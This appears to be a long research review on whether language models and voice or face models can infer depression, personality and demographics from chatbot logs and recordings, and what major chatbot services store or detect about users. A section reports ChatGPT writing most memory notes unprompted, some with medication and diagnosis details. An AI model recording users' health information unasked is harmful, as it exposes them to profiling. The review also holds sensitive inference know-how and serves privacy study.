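No published study appears to have run a strong language model on general chatbot histories from people whose depression scores are known. This is the most important missing experiment on accuracy. A large chatbot company could run the experiment privately without much difficulty, because it already has the histories and would only need to ask some users to fill in a questionnaire.

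A study of characteristics other than mental health gives a rough idea of what might happen. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well both kinds of model inferred country, gender and age bracket from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1. They are averaged over the groups, weighted by group size.

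| | Always guess the most common answer | Conventional model using text features | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, did far better on country, clearly better on gender and hardly any better on age. It had no special training for the task, and it is an old model by late 2026 standards. So how much switching to a language model helps depends on what information the text contains.

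Models might infer depression about as well as they infer country, or about as well as they infer age. Ding and colleagues' study of adolescents' messages is a reason for caution, because models with up to 120 billion parameters learned almost nothing from the messages about how well the adolescents slept or whether they felt they belonged. But people explain themselves to chatbots in a way that teenagers rarely do when messaging friends. A strong model would probably score between 0.591 and 0.88 on general chatbot histories, but there is very little evidence about where in that range.

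### Personality from ChatGPT logs

As with depression, models can predict personality better than chance, but their accuracy is uneven and depends on the topic. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model much smaller and older than those behind today's chatbots, to sort people into three groups on each of the Big Five traits. The models beat random guessing in several cases but not all.

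The clearest gain was for extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This increase is relative, so the gain in percentage points is smaller. If the baseline were one in three, as with random guessing among three equal groups, accuracy would be 48%.

*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the highest accuracy as 61%. The models did best on agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and did poorly on conscientiousness. But conscientiousness was the trait that models inferred best in the interviews Zhu and colleagues analysed, so it isn't settled which traits are easy to infer. Longer chat histories gave better results, which suggests that a regular user reveals more than an occasional one, even if no single conversation reveals much.

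### What redaction leaves behind

Companies and researchers often remove names, addresses and other identifying details from chat logs before sharing them, and treat the rest as safe. Zaman and Garimella tested this practice, starting with how much people disclose. Of the 1.24 million messages in the donated histories, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. The typical user first revealed such information within the first 14% of their history.

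About 12% of the messages with personal information, or 4% of all messages, concerned mood, personality or state of mind. Only about 0.5% of all messages explicitly mentioned mental health, or roughly two in a history of typical length. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used histories from the same pool of donors and found personal health information in 21.3% of conversations. The two sets of figures don't conflict, because their definition included diet, exercise and sleep habits, and one conversation can contain many messages. Both studies used language models for the labelling, and neither had a mental-health questionnaire to compare the labels with. But the figures show that an operator who wants to know about someone's health will often find that the person has already mentioned it.

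Zaman and Garimella then had Llama-3.3-70B find messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as one that began "As a single mother", and removed them. The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age from the remaining messages. Unless it had missed some of these statements while filtering, it could not read the answers directly from the text. It still reached the scores in the table above. For most users whose country or gender it guessed correctly, it had the right answer after the first 5% of their history and did not change it afterwards.

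Redaction could not sensibly remove some of the remaining clues, such as Brazilians mostly writing in Portuguese. Other clues were stereotypes. The model tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the writer was male or lived in the West, and fluent English as a sign of living in the US. It recognised only half of the women and about half of the Pakistani users, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

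People who fit the stereotypes therefore lose their privacy, while people who don't may end up with a false profile. A woman who writes software could get job adverts chosen for a man, or miss adverts meant for her. Removing what she said about herself doesn't prevent this, and may make it worse by deleting the sentence that would have corrected the mistake.

The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT logs were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, but search histories were better for gender, religion and income. A company that holds both kinds of record could presumably make more accurate inferences by combining them.

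Zaman and Garimella didn't collect any mental-health scores, so their results don't show how well a model can find depression in redacted logs. Country and gender stay the same for most people and can affect anything they write, from the currency they mention to the clothes they ask about, whereas depression comes and goes and may not show in a request for a spreadsheet formula. The filter also searched only for statements about demographics, so a message such as "I take antidepressants" could have stayed in. A proper test would remove everything people disclosed about their symptoms and then compare a model's guesses with a questionnaire.

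Removing names and places from text leaves nearly everything that Sehgal and colleagues' model used to infer mental health, such as pronouns, negations and words expressing anxiety. Ordinary redaction would therefore do almost nothing to prevent such inferences. It can make it harder to link the result to a named person, which helps when researchers publish a dataset, but not when the operator already knows whose account it is.

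### Rewriting text to block inference

Researchers have tried to improve on deleting identifiers by rewriting the text. The usual method, as described in *GRASP* (2026), uses two language models. One, the adversary, guesses the writer's private attributes from the text. The other rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the adversary guesses again. *GRASP* instead trains a single model to do both tasks and to judge whether the new version still reads well and means the same thing.

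*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that combining rewriting with a further optimisation method cut the accuracy of attribute guesses from around 50% to below 5%. That figure applies only to open models, as only the rewriting is available for closed models, which include most of the leading chatbots. According to the paper, anonymisation reduces the information available to an attacker but can't fundamentally prevent inference.

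Rewriting can make the chatbot's answer less useful, because details that reveal something about a person may also be needed to answer them. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes removing only what the user's request doesn't require. In the invented message to the sister, a program could cut the lines about waking at four and having cereal for dinner, and the chatbot could still write the text cancelling Saturday. But if the same person asked why they kept waking at four, the program couldn't cut that symptom, because the question is about it.

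These methods would also be harder to apply to depression than to location or age. The rewriting model learns what to change from the adversary's correct guesses, so it would learn little from an adversary that can barely detect depression. The rewriting has to happen before the text reaches the operator, for instance on the user's own phone, because a company that cleans its logs afterwards could already have drawn conclusions from the original text.

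### When a weak inference is still worth having

A clinic could not responsibly use a model like the one Sehgal and colleagues tested. The clinic would contact 95 people who had scored at or above the cut-off and 184 who had scored below it, and would miss another 100 who had scored at or above it.

An advertiser can tolerate such errors, because it only needs the flagged group to contain a higher share of likely customers than a random group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms was a third higher in the flagged group, at 34.1% against 25.5%. With the same mix, a million flagged users would include about 86,000 more such people than a million random ones. Cögendez and colleagues make a related point about personality. According to Desmarais, they consider the risk to any individual quite small but see major risks at large scale, such as manipulation campaigns that spread political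 propaganda.

The argument against worrying about this is that the gain may be too small to be worth paying for. Suppose 4% of people with depression respond to an offer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Showing it to 10,000 random people in Sehgal's sample would get about 177 responses, and showing it to 10,000 people the model flagged would get about 202. That is only 15% more, even though the example assumes that depression makes people four times as likely to respond. If only people with depression responded, the gain would still be only a third. A much stricter cut-off wouldn't help much either. On the bell-curve assumption, a cut-off with 95% specificity would raise precision to only about 39%, while finding fewer than one in ten of the people with depression.

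Cost is a weaker objection when the advertiser also operates the chatbot, because it already has the conversations and counting the words in them costs very little. But the operator can also read what users say directly, which is better information than a weak inference. When a user writes that they haven't slept for a week, the operator can place an advert for sleeping aids next to the reply without estimating anyone's PHQ-8 score. The word-count model would be useful only if it added to what people disclose and ask about at that moment, and at an AUROC of 0.591 it probably wouldn't add much.

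Weak inferences can also be good enough for helping people if mistakes do little harm. Sehgal and colleagues found that, in health conversations, ChatGPT recommended professional help about as often to higher scorers (16.9% of the time) as to the rest (16.0%). They suggest that a chatbot could point to sources of help when someone discloses much more than usual. A person who didn't need the suggestion could ignore it. The team rejects silent screening of private histories, partly because the predictions are so poor.

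The economic objection is much less reassuring for a model as accurate as Slingshot's. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, slightly more than half of those flagged at a strict cut-off were depressed. Showing the same hypothetical offer to the flagged group would get about twice as many responses per advert as showing it to random users. So far, the evidence for that accuracy comes only from people who chose to confide in a mental-health chatbot, and an operator would also have the most reliable inferences and the most detailed disclosures about these people.

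## Voice and face recordings

Someone who types to a chatbot can reread the message and delete anything they want to keep private. The person in the invented example could have asked for the text to their sister without mentioning the early waking or the cereal. If they had used the chatbot's voice mode, the recording would also have contained their pitch, pauses and speaking speed, and a video call would have added their face. People can't control these signals for long, and most don't know which of them a model uses.

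Most of the research uses interviews, phone calls and short recordings that volunteers made for a study. People may talk differently to a chatbot, so the accuracy figures below are only a rough guide to what a chatbot company could achieve with recordings of its users.

### How a voice or a face becomes a score

People in a depressive episode tend to hesitate and stutter more, pause longer and more often, and speak more slowly, according to earlier research reviewed in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025). Researchers also measure pitch and how much it varies. *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) reports that depressed and control speakers differ in the dynamics of their speech movements, especially those of the tongue. These differences don't necessarily correspond to anything a listener would notice, such as a quieter voice.

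*Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that depressed people move their heads less and show fewer friendly expressions and more contempt. One research group found that depressed people smiled often but briefly, so counting smiles could be misleading. Software can also track where someone is looking and how often they blink.

Older systems measure each of these cues, such as the average speed of head movements, and fit a statistical model to the measurements. Newer ones start with a neural network trained for another task, such as speech recognition, and train it further to predict people's questionnaire scores. The network can use cues that nobody thought to measure, but this makes it hard to tell whether it is responding to depression or to something that happened to go with depression in the training data.

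### Kintsugi's voice test

Mazur and colleagues tested a tool made by Kintsugi, a Californian start-up. Three of the five authors worked for the company and owned equity in it. The team recruited 14,898 adults in the US and Canada through social media. Each person filled in the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. They trained a model on 10,442 recordings and tested it on the other 4,456, using a PHQ-9 score of 10 as the cut-off. They reported 71.3% sensitivity and 73.5% specificity.

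Those figures leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, whom the model did not classify because its confidence was too low. It classified only about 57% of the whole group correctly. Leaving uncertain cases unclassified is sensible in a clinic, where a doctor can follow up with a questionnaire, but it makes the model look more accurate than it would be if it had to classify everyone.

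The model's precision was as high as 69.3% partly because about 45% of participants had scored 10 or more. If only 8.6% had, as in the 2006 telephone survey of American adults, its precision would be about 20%, close to that of the imaginary test used earlier.

The model's results also differed between men and women. It identified 74.0% of the women who had scored 10 or more but only 59.3% of the men, and it wrongly flagged fewer men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to link a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression, because depression is less common among men. If so, a masculine voice could lower a person's score regardless of how they feel.

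Kintsugi never got the tool cleared for sale as a medical device. It announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business, according to AI Directory. Accounts differ on how far it got with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kintsugi's slides describe a study comparing the tool with structured clinical interviews as part of its FDA submission, but Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) says the company spent four years and $16 million on regulatory work and never filed.

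When Kintsugi closed, its founder, Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* the release of its core work as open source. Anyone can now download a later version of the model under a licence that allows commercial use. Its documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists research and clinical support as the intended uses and warns against diagnosis without clinical oversight, but a developer can run the model on any recording. Another developer has published a 185 MB version for use directly on devices, described in *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*. Kintsugi could not sell a depression test to clinics because it lacked FDA clearance, but an app developer with no medical purpose can get one for free.

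### What the released model picks up

*Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes the released model and was written by the three engineers who built it. They had recordings of about 35,000 people talking for around a minute about something unrelated to mental health, such as a favourite holiday, sport or actor. They tested the model on 5,353 people whose voices were not in the training data. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 71%. The AUROCs below are averages over two PHQ-9 cut-offs, 10 and 15.

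| What the model received | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.747 |
| Audio only | 0.771 |
| Audio and transcript | 0.789 |
| Audio only, with one part trained to imitate the transcript model | 0.788 |
| Cloned voices reading a passage from *Frankenstein* | 0.69 |
| Cloned voices reading a passage from *1984* | 0.67 |

The results don't fully support the documentation's description of the model as working only from the sound of speech, not its words. For privacy reasons, the team could release only a model that makes no transcript, so they trained part of it to take audio and reproduce the representation a text model had formed from the transcript. An operator could therefore truthfully promise not to transcribe calls and still use some of the information in the words.

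To see how much the sound alone contributed, Abramenko and colleagues cloned the voices in 590 recordings and had every clone read the same passages. The AUROC fell from 0.79 to just under 0.7, so the words mattered, but the voice still carried some information. Cloning may have removed real signs of depression, such as hesitation, which would make the voice seem less informative than it is. But a clone also keeps the speaker's sex and approximate age, both of which are related to depression, so the model might have done better than chance without detecting any effect of depression on the voice.

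The released model gives separate scores for depression and anxiety, but the two correlate at 0.999, while people's actual scores on the depression and anxiety questionnaires correlate at 0.846. Abramenko and colleagues can't explain this. A company that used both of the model's scores would learn almost nothing from the second, and might do better to treat either one as a rough measure of distress.

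### Recorded calls with a health insurer

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used 2,007 recorded calls, none made for an experiment, between health plan members and case managers, who had asked the PHQ-9 questions during the call. The team cut the questionnaire from the transcripts and covered it with white noise in the audio. A model made by Ellipsis Health, which employed several of the authors, estimated depression severity from the words and the sound. On 671 calls held back for the final test, its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the cut-off, and its estimates were off by an average of 4.06 points on the 24-point scale.

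This is slightly better than Kintsugi's result, but the task was probably easier. The callers were discussing their care, often with a mental health professional, and had good reason to mention symptoms outside the questionnaire, so the result is more relevant to someone confiding in a chatbot than to someone asking it for a recipe.

The members had agreed to be recorded "for quality and training purposes", a phrase common in call centres. The hospital network's review board classed the project as quality improvement and exempted it from continuing oversight. The calls date back to 2019, so a recording can be used to infer someone's mental health years after they agreed to it for another reason.

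### Models that recognise the speaker

Some academic papers report far better results than either company, with accuracies above 90%. Many of these papers use DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews conducted by an on-screen character under a human operator's control. Researchers usually cut each interview into short segments to get more training examples. If they then divide the segments at random, parts of the same interview end up in both the training data and the test, a problem called speaker leakage. Every segment from one person has the same label, so a model can do well on the test by recognising a voice and repeating that person's label.

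Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much difference leakage makes. They randomly divided the speakers into a group of 151 and a group of 38. They set aside half of each of the 38 people's segments for the test, 714 in total, and kept the other 714 so that they could add them to the training data. Then they trained the same model twice, on sets of equal size, and gave both versions the same test.

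| | Test speakers not in training | Test speakers also in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training segments from the other 151 speakers | 5,117 | 4,403 |
| Training segments from the 38 test speakers | 0 | 714 |
| Total training segments | 5,117 | 5,117 |
| Accuracy at detecting depression | 58.74% | 97.65% |

Both versions had the same test and the same amount of training data, so the extra 39 points must come from having the test speakers' voices in the training data. The version that reached 97.65% could also identify which of the 38 people was speaking with 91% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. About 70% of the people in the dataset weren't depressed, so in a test group with the same mix, labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been more accurate than the version trained without the test speakers' voices.

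Yeh and colleagues tried to fix the problem by penalising the model for keeping information about who was speaking. It still identified the speaker 67% of the time when the test voices were in the training data, and its accuracy on new speakers rose only to 62%. Of the 12 versions they trained, the most accurate on new speakers reached 70%.

The Kintsugi and Ellipsis Health tests kept training and test speakers apart, so their lower scores are more believable than the academic ones above 90%. Leakage could still cause errors in a service that people use repeatedly. A model trained on a user's recordings from a depressed period might recognise the voice a year later and classify the user as depressed even after they had recovered. DAIC-WOZ has only one interview per person, so it can't show whether a model detects changes in a person's condition.

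In the same experiment, some versions identified the speaker 96% of the time, so removing the name from a recording does little to anonymise it if someone has another sample of the speaker's voice.

### When nobody mentions symptoms

Even without leakage, results from these interviews are unreliable. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) examined E-DAIC, an extended version of the dataset with 275 participants. Most researchers report results on the same 56 participants, the official test set. Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 versions of a model and ranked them both on the official test set and by repeated tests on the other 219 participants. The version that ranked first on the 219 ranked 20th on the official test set, and the version that ranked first on the official test set ranked 41st on the 219. When they repeatedly redrew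 the 56 test participants at random, allowing repeats, the official test set's top version stayed first only 32% of the time.

With so few people in the test, an apparent improvement can come from a single person. In *HiMA-MDD*, Chen and Peng (2026) added voice features, including scores from Kintsugi's released model, to a system that reads interview transcripts. Accuracy on the official test rose from 78.6% to 80.4%, which is 45 correct answers instead of 44.

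Ishikawa and Duke also took published models that had done almost perfectly on their original datasets and tested them on others without retraining. A text model for Chinese interviews had an AUROC of 0.98 on its own dataset. It scored 0.67 on a second Chinese dataset and between 0.42 and 0.56 on a third, depending on how severe the depression had to be to count. The voice part of an Italian system scored 0.77 on one Chinese dataset but 0.52 on E-DAIC, barely better than guessing. The datasets differ in language, questions and definitions of depression, so some drop in performance was inevitable, but a chatbot company applying a published model to its own users would face differences at least as large.

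The audit's last test is the most relevant to chat logs. Ellie asks people directly how they have been feeling and what they feel guilty about. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find passages in each person's interview with a lot of talk about symptoms and passages with very little, then scored both kinds with the text and audio models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text model's depression score was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's score barely changed (−0.004).

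The text model was therefore relying largely on what people talked about. That is legitimate evidence in an interview about mental health, but a history of spreadsheet questions and holiday plans would probably give such a model much less evidence. This is consistent with the gap between the results for the mental-health chatbot Ash and those for ordinary ChatGPT histories.

Text can contain useful information even when people don't mention symptoms. The audit doesn't rule this out, because it measured how far scores moved between passages, not how well the passages that mentioned few symptoms separated depressed people from others. Kintsugi's transcripts are better evidence. People were talking about hobbies and holidays, yet a text model reached an AUROC of 0.747 from about a minute of speech, much better than the 0.591 that Sehgal and colleagues got from ChatGPT histories.

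Part of the explanation is probably the same as for Ash. Kintsugi's engineers had more people to train on, a model that could use word order, and questionnaire answers from about the same time as the recordings. Some speakers may also have mentioned their health without being asked, and someone talking about a favourite holiday may reveal more than someone asking for a formula. Still, the result strengthens the case that 0.591 reflects the method at least as much as the material, and that avoiding the subject of mental health protects people only partly.

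The audio model's steady score could mean that the voice carries the same signs of depression whatever the person is talking about, but a model that had learned nothing about depression would score just as steadily. The second explanation may be at least partly right, because audio did not consistently improve predictions elsewhere in the audit.

### Faces

The evidence on faces is even weaker. Bilalpur and colleagues used two sets of videos. In one, 148 mothers, 73 of them depressed, spent about 15 minutes trying to resolve a disagreement with their child. The other contained 135 interviews with 50 patients being treated for depression. The team compared a classical model, which used measurements of facial movements and head motion, with a neural network pretrained on nine million face images.

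The classical model did slightly better than the neural network, with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 for the mothers and 0.63 for the patients, compared with 0.60 and 0.58. These scores are not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the team trained the models on one setting and tested them on the other, no version scored above 0.54. Signs of depression in a clinical interview apparently differ from those in a parent's argument with a teenager, and there is no particular reason to expect either to resemble the signs when someone talks to a phone.

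Some early figures were much higher. A 2009 study from the same Pittsburgh research programme reported 88% accuracy from a single movement at the corner of the mouth.

Depression also meant something different in the two sets of videos. The depressed mothers had a history of treatment and current symptoms, while the comparison group had neither. The patients had all been depressed at the start of treatment, so the model had to distinguish those who were still unwell from those who had improved. MoodCapture, a 2024 study from Dartmouth College, set a similar task using more than 125,000 photos taken over 90 days by the front phone cameras of 177 people with diagnosed major depression. A model that can follow changes in people known to be ill can't necessarily identify depressed people in the general public.

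Smiles are only indirect evidence about depression, since people who have it still smile. A smile may reflect someone's mood, which can change within minutes, while depression is a group of symptoms that last for weeks. Well-being is broader than mood and includes how satisfied people are with their lives.

*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Google employees, studied smiling in the daily lives of 233 American adults. Over a week, their phones recorded 405,448 eight-second clips, each starting after the owner unlocked the screen, and software estimated how strongly the person was smiling. Smiling was lowest on Monday and highest on Sunday, and the pattern over the week correlated at 0.92 with happiness in a national poll.

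That number comes from comparing seven daily averages. The comparison didn't use the participants' own reports of happiness, so it doesn't show that smiles reveal how happy a particular person is. The effects within individuals were small. The effect size between each person's most and least active days was 0.235, which means that about 59% of people smiled more on the active day if the differences followed a bell curve. For bright and dim days, it was 0.191, or about 58%. People also differed widely in how much they normally smiled, so a low score may only mean that someone rarely smiles at a phone.

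The participants had agreed to the recordings for a study of heart-rate monitoring and for general research, and didn't know that anyone would analyse their smiles. They could review and delete clips before sharing them. Poh and colleagues expect a real product to work without this review, because it would analyse video on the phone and keep only the smile scores. They also warn that the technology could be used for surveillance or manipulation.

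A person's reaction at a given moment may be more useful for manipulating them than a weak guess about whether they are depressed. The Google software was about 91% accurate at telling whether a face in a photo was smiling, far better than any of the face models above were at detecting depression. Researchers have also tried using heart rate and pupil size to guide persuasion. European law restricts some uses of emotion recognition. A smile is hard to interpret without knowing what caused it. Poh and colleagues had no record of what was on the screen, but a chatbot's operator would have the text the chatbot wrote.

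## What chatbot services store and infer about their users

The features that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe to their users are simpler than the depression models in the research. ChatGPT saves notes on what people tell it. All four companies use software to check conversations for signs of a mental health crisis, and OpenAI also estimates which users are under 18. Most users never ask for these features, some of which produce records about their health or state of mind.

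### The notes ChatGPT takes

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from one conversation into later ones. Its original form is a list of short notes, such as "User is learning Python." OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was steering ChatGPT away from noting sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the US, who requested their data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated it. ChatGPT writes a note by calling an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a confirmation in the exported data. The team searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the note and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 donors.

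The team then searched those messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the notes (4%) followed an explicit request. Judging by this keyword search, ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the notes for personal data and special category data, which includes health data, as the GDPR defines them. GPT-4o also labelled psychological content.

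| Type of content | Share of notes | Share of the 65 people with at least one such note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data, such as a name | 28% | 91% |
| Special category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health information | about 4% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

The 52% is less alarming than it sounds, because "psychological content" meant any reference to a mental state. Of these notes, 73% recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion. The notes about emotions made up about 7% of all notes, and some were very personal, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

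The 7% figure for special category data is also uncertain because GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of human reviewers. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English notes, they agreed with each other on the two legal categories 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. Because most notes contain nothing sensitive, even a low rate of false positives could inflate the figure considerably. If GPT-4o had wrongly put 3% of the ordinary notes in the special category, about 60 of the roughly 140 notes it put there would be errors. Any special category notes it missed would make the true figure higher. Agreement on psychological content was much higher, at 93%.

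Most of the notes recorded what users had disclosed, rather than inferences about them. GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as stated or closely paraphrased by users, 14% as following logically from what users wrote, and 9% as having weak support or none. Someone who asked for bands like Nirvana got the note "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess. Some notes that seemed unsupported came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of notes are directly grounded in what users wrote, is less informative because it measures how many of a note's words appear in the user's history, and common words will appear in any long history.

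In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella ran a similar analysis of ChatGPT's 12,112 notes on 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had written 99.4% of the notes without being asked. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than preferences, projects or working styles. Only 84 notes, on 46 users, fell into a narrow "highly sensitive" category, and 23 of those were medical. One listed six drugs, most with doses, including antipsychotics and an antidepressant. Another recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder.

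More than a quarter of the users also had notes identifying other people, such as their children or former partners, who had no way of knowing the notes existed. Garimella used GPT-5 for the labelling and describes the work as a first pass that may contain errors.

An operator looking for users with mental health problems can search notes like these much faster than full chat histories, because ChatGPT has already picked out the lasting facts.

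### How memory has changed

Dash and colleagues' figures describe a system that OpenAI has since largely rebuilt. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that reviews past chats and determines what to carry forward. A more capable version began rolling out on 4 June 2026 (Thurrott, *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*). It continually updates a broad summary of the user instead of keeping a list of separate notes.

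The new system can draw on more material, including past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Dash and colleagues give a rough idea of what less selective note-taking would store. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's notes and ran them on users' other questions too. The share of notes with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. There would also be many more notes in total.

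The new system should also be better at dropping old information. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That would help with profiles that still describe someone as depressed years after an episode. But depression, unlike a trip, has no set end date, so the summary may stay wrong unless the person happens to mention feeling better.

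OpenAI's statements about sensitive information have become less reassuring. The company now warns that such information can appear in memory if users share it, but another of its help pages, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, still says that ChatGPT is trained not to note health details unprompted. Both statements can be true if the training often fails. OpenAI reports testing the new memory system on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current, but not on leaving out health information. It also tells organisations in regulated fields such as healthcare not to enter patients' health information when using the new system, which is off by default for them.

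Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't show everything that ChatGPT may use. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete both the chat and any separate note made from it, because deleting one leaves the other. The option "Don't mention this again" deletes neither. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

### Rewriting questions before ChatGPT receives them

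Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns people what ChatGPT might record about them from a question and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The person can get much the same advice without saying that they use cannabis.

GPT-4o first wrote impersonal versions of the donors' questions. The team used examples from five donors to teach three smaller open models to do the same, either through further training or by putting ten examples in the prompt. For about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to write a note, they then asked GPT-4o which version, the original or the rewrite, tied the subject less closely to the user. It chose the rewrite 94.4% of the time for the models given further training and every time for the prompted ones. Two of the researchers reached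 similar verdicts, and judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87% to 91% of the rewritten questions.

The paper summarises this as over 94% of rewritten questions preventing attribution, but the test shows less than that, because a question can be less personal than the original and still reveal a lot about the person asking. The team didn't report whether ChatGPT wrote fewer notes when it received the rewritten questions, which would have been a more direct test.

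The tool can't remove information that the operator already has, such as the original question in a chat history or a diagnosis in a summary based on that history. The rewritten question also still comes from the user's own account. A single question about quitting cannabis could come from a worried parent, but ten over a month, mostly at 3 am, would suggest that the user is asking about their own use. The tool therefore probably helps most with occasional questions and least with someone who confides in a chatbot every night.

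### Crisis detection

A company that wants to help users in danger has to work out which users are at risk. Some disclose this by saying outright that they plan to kill themselves. For others, the software has to infer the risk from indirect signs.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how common sensitive conversations are. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, and mania is a state of extreme energy and elevated or irritable mood.

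| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users |
| --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

Out of every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They are counts of people whose conversations met OpenAI's criteria, not diagnoses. The company warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the estimates a lot.

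Because suicide planning is rare, false alarms are also hard to avoid. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 9,985, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, about 57% of the flags would be right. OpenAI makes the same point without giving its error rates, and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

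How much a false alarm matters depends on who finds out. When their systems flag a user, Anthropic and Google usually show that user where to get help. Anthropic runs a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with links to crisis helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone, and that it doesn't send conversations to the helplines. Google's *An update on our mental health work* says its Gemini chatbot shows a "Help is available" panel when someone may need mental health information, and a one-touch link to a hotline when the conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the hotline link stays on screen as the conversation continues.

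OpenAI and Meta may also alert someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains how an adult can choose one person for the company to alert. If the software finds signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff may review the conversation for this purpose only after ChatGPT has told the user. If they agree that the situation looks serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way, but doesn't share any of the conversation.

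Meta alerts parents who supervise their teenager's account when the teenager's chats show signs of distress (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that a person reviews every flagged chat, that Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is unclear, and that the alert leaves out the exact message. The alerts started in July 2026 in the US, UK, Australia and Canada.

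Risk may also become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In OpenAI's own tests, which were designed to be difficult, the summaries helped improve the rate of safe responses across conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so at least some contained mistakes.

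### Age prediction

OpenAI also infers whether users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists as signals the age a user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. If the system predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive content such as sexual roleplay and turns off adverts.

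The company acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate. Of the characteristics Llama-3.3-70B inferred from the chat histories Zaman and Garimella studied, it did worst on age, although sorting people into age brackets is a different task than distinguishing teenagers from adults.

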